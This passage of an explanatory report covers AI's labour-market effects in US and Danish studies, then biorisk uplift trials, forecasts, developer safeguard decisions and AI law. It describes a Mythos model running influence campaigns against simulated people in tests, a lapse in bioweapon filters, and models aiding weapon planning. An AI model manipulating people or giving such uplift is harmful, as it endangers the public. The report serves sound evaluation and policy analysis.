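The occupations were also on different paths before ChatGPT. The exposed ones did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed, but have since lost about 30. The end of that boom could account for about 13 of those 30 points. AI is a plausible explanation for the other 17.

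The size of the national effect is uncertain because ADP's clients are not typical of American employers. The study includes few firms with under ten staff, and young people may have found work at small new firms outside the sample. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points in a large government survey (95% confidence interval from a loss of 5.5 to a gain of 1.1). In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differed mainly in education, health and public administration, where the survey showed young workers in exposed jobs doing better than the rest.

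### Danish workers and firms

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to find out who was using AI. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and teaching. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, six months more than in their 2025 version.

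Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots, and who did, earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes over time instead of levels, found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day.

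Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, and some had new tasks such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to have moved into a new occupation. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few moved to change the average.

As in the US, young people's employment had declined in several exposed Danish occupations, but it had not declined more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The largest effect consistent with the data was a fall of 0.33 percentage points in young workers' share of jobs at those workplaces. Because these made up 43% of the total, encouraging chatbot use could account for at most 0.14 points of the overall decline of about 0.6 points.

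A later Danish study by Bonin and colleagues did find an effect. They followed the firms that first reported using AI in 2023, estimated each firm's growth path from 2021 and 2022, and compared its later departure from that path with the departures of firms reporting no AI. Adopters were about 6% below their paths after two years and 11% below by late 2025. All of the average shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Employment at adopters fell about 25% below its path in exposed occupations and 7% below in others, mainly because the firms hired fewer people.

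These losses were too small to show up in total employment in Denmark. Exposed industries lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that decline to AI adoption. The rest arose because those industries had more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

A clear saving within a firm may not reduce total employment. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the businesses most exposed to AI replaced each $1 of labour spending with $0.03 of AI spending. If the firm expands or cuts its prices, some of the remaining $0.97 will pay for other people's work.

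### Why the employment studies disagree

The studies answer different questions, as this table shows.

| | Comparison | Data end | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young US workers in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users, and workplaces with and without encouragement | December 2024 | No average effect above 2% on earnings or hours |
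| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 and firms reporting no AI | Late 2025 | Employment 11% below its earlier path |

Suppose that firms with AI cut junior hiring in an exposed occupation by 12%, and firms without it cut junior hiring by 10% because they expect to need fewer juniors soon. Hiring in other occupations stays the same. Comparing the exposed occupation with the others shows a fall of about 11%, but comparing firms within the exposed occupation shows a difference of only 2 percentage points, even though AI caused the whole decline.

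Now suppose that AI had no effect and a surplus of graduates led every firm in the occupation to cut junior hiring by 11%. Comparing occupations would again show an 11% drop, while comparing firms would correctly show no effect from AI. The American method can therefore wrongly attribute to AI declines in hiring that have other causes in exposed occupations, and the Danish methods can miss effects that reach every employer.

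Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such general effects and found that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark. Using a model of the labour market, they also estimated that spillovers to non-users were small. These results are reassuring about the occupations as a whole, but less so about new entrants, whose losses could be offset in the totals by gains among older colleagues. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible cause of the decline.

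Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them on the job. The study therefore compared workplaces with more AI use to workplaces with less, which tends to make any effect look smaller.

Timing explains part of the disagreement. Humlum and Vestergaard's data end before coding agents became common, while the American data include 18 more months. But the ADP data already showed a sizeable gap by 2024, and Bonin and colleagues found a 6% shortfall in Denmark about two years after adoption, so the later data cannot explain all of the disagreement.

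The two Danish studies also defined adoption differently. Only a small group of firms was already using AI in 2023, whereas by late 2024 nearly half of the surveyed workplaces encouraged chatbots. The early adopters may have changed more in response to AI, or they may have been unusual in other ways. For example, a firm that had been growing by 10% a year and slowed to 5% would be about 9% below its old path after two years, even if AI had no effect. Comparing it with other firms corrects for this only if those firms would have slowed as much. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that adoption caused the shortfall.

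There is fairly strong evidence in both countries that entry-level work has declined in some exposed occupations. How much of the decline AI caused remains uncertain, and none of the three studies found large job losses across the economy. A US study that linked payrolls to each firm's use of AI could help reconcile the results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not make this link because ADP had removed the firms' identities.

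### What records of AI use add

Exposure ratings describe what a model could do, which may be far from what people ask it to do. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to a US government list of occupational tasks and estimates each task's share of use. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined such data with ratings of what models can do. According to IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026), their measure covered 33% of work in computing and mathematical occupations, while models could in theory do 94%. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations fell by about 14% after ChatGPT's release, relative to the rate in unexposed occupations.

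The index also separates conversations in which Claude does a task for someone (automation) from those in which it helps the person do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this distinction to test whether AI replaces young workers or supports them. Growth in young workers' employment was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with an automation share one standard deviation above average. Supportive use showed no such association. The link with automation was weaker for older workers and similar in later releases of the index. Interest rates or remote work could explain a general decline in office jobs more easily than they could explain this pattern.

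Whether AI does a task or helps a person do it is only a rough guide to who loses work. Someone who has Claude write a whole report may spend the time saved on other duties, and a team that works closely with Claude may need one fewer person. Hiring can also affect how much a firm uses AI, since a firm that cannot find junior staff may give their tasks to a model.

Anthropic's records cover only its own users, so the index partly reflects which occupations prefer Claude. If programmers favour Claude and lawyers use a competitor, law will look less affected than it is. The March 2025 release covered only Anthropic's consumer product, while later releases include use through other companies' software, so changes in the index may result from this wider coverage. The index also depends on a model's classification of text that outsiders cannot read, as does the monitoring of conversations for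 harm.

### Who chooses which effects count

Researchers study employment so closely partly because payrolls and tax records already exist. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, proposed a much wider list. Some of their categories concern the system itself, such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Five concern its effects on society:

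- trustworthiness and autonomy, including trust in the media and over-reliance on AI
- inequality, marginalisation and violence
- concentration of authority, including surveillance and military use
- labour and creativity
- ecosystem and environment

The employment studies and the story experiment both belong to the fourth category. There are no monthly data on how far AI has concentrated authority, so researchers who start from the available data will probably leave that effect out. A list of categories makes such gaps visible, but researchers still have to decide how to measure each effect and how much weight to give it.

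The choice also matters within a category. In the ADP data, total employment rose while young people's employment in exposed jobs fell, so the same records can support an optimistic or a pessimistic conclusion. Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and young women saw steeper average declines than young men. Neither pay nor hours would show whether work had become duller or whether juniors were learning less because a model did the tasks they used to practise on.

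Organisations that hold the data strongly influence these choices. Anthropic decided which categories its index would use. ADP supplied the payroll records, helps fund the Stanford laboratory that studied them, and could review the paper to protect confidential information. These arrangements limit which questions outsiders can study, though they do not show that the results are biased.

People affected by a system may care about different outcomes. A school might judge a chatbot by exam results, while teachers watch their workload and parents worry about whether children still read. Researchers can ask each group what matters to them before choosing measures, then publish the outcomes they chose and those they left out. They may still have to report conflicting results. In the story experiment, AI made individual stories better but less varied, which is a loss for someone who reads a hundred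 of them but not for someone who reads only one.

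## Using the results in release decisions and law

An uplift trial may show that a model doubles people's chance of completing a dangerous task. A developer deciding whether to release the model, and on what terms, also needs to know how much harm would follow. That depends on several other quantities, most of which uplift trials do not measure.

### From uplift to expected harm

For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is roughly:

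expected harm = people who try × chance of success × (1 − chance of being stopped) × harm per attack

"Success" means completing every step of the route. The chance of being stopped is the chance that the police or someone else prevents an attack that would otherwise have worked. The harm a model adds is the result with the model minus the result without it.

All the numbers in this table are invented. In each row the model doubles the chance of success, and the authorities stop half of the attacks.

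| | People who try each year | Success without and with the model | Extra attacks per year | Deaths per attack | Extra expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small poisoning | 200 | 5% and 10% | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Epidemic, almost impossible to cause | 10 | 0.01% and 0.02% | 0.0005 | 1 million | 500 |
| Epidemic, hard to cause | 10 | 1% and 2% | 0.05 | 1 million | 50,000 |

The risk ratio is 2 in every row, but the last row adds 2,500 times as many expected deaths as the first. The two epidemic rows differ only in how often people succeed without the model. A trial's control arm gives some evidence about that rate, even when the trial finds no uplift. METR's post on the Active Site trial lists this evidence among the trial's main benefits, because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided.

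A model can also change how many people attempt an attack. If 15 people attempted the last kind of attack because a model made it look feasible, there would be 0.15 attacks a year instead of 0.05, and the model would have added twice as much risk as the table shows. The misuse that developers catch gives them some evidence about attempts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes such cases and judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of what each attacker did. It doesn't include attackers who went undetected, and the number of hackers is a poor guide to how many people want a biological weapon.

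Safeguards reduce the number of attackers who get the model's help. If filters defeat nine attackers in ten, the average chance of success in the last row is 1.1% instead of 2%, and the extra risk falls by nine-tenths. This holds only if the filters are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biology filters did not cover its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access. A later review of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic had published a risk report in February without knowing about the gap, and has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

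Developers tend to state their conclusions qualitatively. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, observes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats chemical and biological weapons less formally than misaligned AI. Anthropic's February report gave three reasons why it is hard to infer real-world risk from test results: the company does not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, and the tests use safe stand-ins for the dangerous work. If three of the inputs multiplied in a risk estimate could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The calculation is still useful for identifying which input people disagree about.

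### What forecasters made of the Active Site trial

Where nobody can measure an input, researchers can ask for forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute did this for the Active Site trial. Before the results were in, 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. The table gives median forecasts.

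| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists know the work best, yet they were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

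The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

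The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the forecasters' median estimate of the probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Parry and colleagues describe this as a fivefold uplift accompanied by a doubling of the risk, though the risk increases by a factor of about 2.3.

Why would risk rise so much less than novices' success? One simple explanation is that only part of it depends on novices. If a third of the risk grew in proportion to their success and the rest stayed the same, a fivefold uplift would multiply the total by:

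2/3 + (1/3 × 5) ≈ 2.3

If half the novices with LLMs succeeded, the same split gives a risk of 1.2%, close to the forecasters' median of 1.3% for that case. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, and some may have taken a large uplift among novices as a sign that models were helping experts too. But the definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which novices' skills would hardly affect.

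These figures are informed opinions about what a trial implies about risk, and nobody can check them the way Parry and colleagues checked the forecasts of the trial. If no outbreak happens in 2028, that will fit an estimate of 0.005% about as well as one of 1%. The forecasts in the second survey were closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so the agreement may partly reflect imitation.

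### How developers have acted on the evidence

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, meant to withstand capable attackers not backed by a state. They included filters to block help with weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below that level. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not determined that Opus 4 needed them.

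The uplift trial was part of the evidence. Anthropic reports that plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 25% on average in the control group, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. The ratio of the Opus 4 score to the control score was 2.53, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. But the trial did not rule out a ratio above the threshold, because 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, which was within the 13-point margin around the Opus 4 score. Specialists from Deloitte had also found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages. Sonnet 4, with a ratio of 1.70, kept the lighter safeguards.

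The 2.53 ratio compares marks for written plans, not chances of success, so using it to calculate expected harm would be a mistake. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and a plan with 63% of the marks may have no chance of working if it contains one fatal error. A threshold set as a ratio also depends on how well the control group does. If the controls had scored 40%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 2.5, and no model could have reached the threshold.

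Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that developers' tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still found the precaution largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. That judgment seems right, since the company could relax the measure later.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its "High" level for biology by uplift. A model reaches that level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The framework relies on automated tests for routine checks and allows slower work, such as laboratory studies, where more evidence is needed. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive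 evidence that the product had reached the level, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.

The same version of OpenAI's framework stopped tracking persuasion, whereas Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind that assessment. Their experiments measured influence on decisions involving small bonuses and invented products, so DeepMind had to judge what the odds ratios implied about severe harm.

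Release decisions now often concern who gets which version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Everyone can use the form with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for the other. The most useful trial for such a decision would compare people using the two forms.

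### Whether developers still run trials with people

AI developers still test models with people, but comparison groups without the model have become less common. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it reserved uplift trials for models below the frontier, where it was unclear which safeguards a model needed. Its strongest models already had the stricter safeguards, and another trial was unlikely to change that. In April, it nevertheless ran a trial of Mythos Preview that included a group with only internet access. By September, it had almost reversed its rule, saying that it might omit trials for models that did not push the frontier.

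Mythos 5.1 did advance the frontier, but everyone in the human exercises that Anthropic reported had the model. The same was apparently true of its successor, Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the November system card, quotes results from exercises in which teams had 16 hours to complete a scenario. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in another, said they could not have finished in that time without Mythos 5.2. Graders thought that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

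Such an estimate is much cheaper than running a control arm. But the programmers in METR's study misjudged even their own time savings, so we have little reason to trust an estimate of 15 days for work that nobody attempted without the model.

Anthropic tested manipulation on simulated people. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran influence campaigns against them and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second, more serious level of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were not human. Counting manipulative tactics would not be conclusive either, because in DeepMind's experiments more tactics did not reliably mean more influence.

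Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons, according to The Next Web. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new definition. Comparing people who use a model with a control group gives direct evidence of whether it helps significantly, but assessing whether it can substitute for experts requires comparing specialists with less expert people who use the model, as in the exercise on crop disease.

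Anthropic's reasons for placing its models below that threshold are largely qualitative. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas, planned too optimistically and made errors that only an expert would catch. thezvi agrees with the decision for Mythos 5.2 but asks what result would have changed it. Unless that is set in advance, successive models can each pass with a modest improvement, even if the total improvement is large.

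### Why trials are slower than releases

According to METR, companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and release. The laboratory work in the Active Site trial alone took eight weeks. Time is short even for tests without participants. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release.

One reply is to keep a trial team permanently ready. METR's author, who proposes large trials about twice a year, thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise such work, not money. AI companies could pool their contributions, or government institutes could run the trials. A trial could also run continuously, with new participants joining as new models appear. Developers would still release models between trials, and would tighten safeguards if a later result called for it.

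Releasing a model before the trial works only if the developer can reverse its decision and a few months of extra risk would be tolerable. The developer can later add a filter to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model. If either condition fails, the developer has to run the trial before release or assume a bad result.

Forecasts are quick and can cover models that do not exist yet. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with LLMs to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But they had overestimated how much LLMs would help in the laboratory, and forecasters elsewhere have often underestimated how fast models would improve on benchmarks. Because forecasters err in both directions, a developer can't correct for their errors with a fixed adjustment. Forecasts are more useful for recording,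 before a trial, which results would change people's minds.

Proxy tests are the usual substitute for measuring uplift directly, but they were good at ruling out danger only while models did worse than experts. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic keeps under lighter safeguards, scores 39.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' average. If every current model passes a test, its results can't help decide which models need stricter safeguards. Other tests may not measure the right thing. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that evades suppliers' checks, because designs that score well may not work biologically.

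The remaining reply is to keep a safety margin by acting on a warning sign well before the feared capability is certain. The safeguards must therefore already exist. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began work on them while its newest model, Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. METR's author recommends that other developers also start early, since filters take months to build and using them early gives time to reduce false alarms. The drawback is that filters also block legitimate biologists. Anthropic accepted some of this drawback for Mythos 5.1, restricting help with sensitive research although it judged the model to be below the threshold for novel weapons.

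Of these replies, only a standing team produces new evidence about people. The others need that evidence to stay accurate, so they are useful between trials but are poor permanent replacements for them.

### What the law requires

A law can require a developer to evaluate a model, publish the results, or report incidents to an authority. A duty to publish has little effect if the developer never evaluated the model.

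Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

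Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter lists human uplift studies among the acceptable evaluation methods, alongside benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. A signatory therefore does not have to run a trial if other methods are good enough for the risk.

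The chapter also requires monitoring after release. Signatories can use user feedback, incident forms or privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and they must give suitable independent evaluators access to the model. Before release, they send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The public may see only a summary. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health. The deadline is ten days if a model may have contributed to a death.

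Article 5 of the Act separately bans certain manipulative practices, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where the practices cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An experiment with a harmless outcome can still support the risk assessment under the Code.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires AI developers to publish information and report incidents. Its strictest rules apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They have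 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but does not specify which tests to run. A firm promise to run uplift trials would thus become enforceable, which gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will". A developer can still change a threshold, but if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for the California law and the EU Code.

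Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits.
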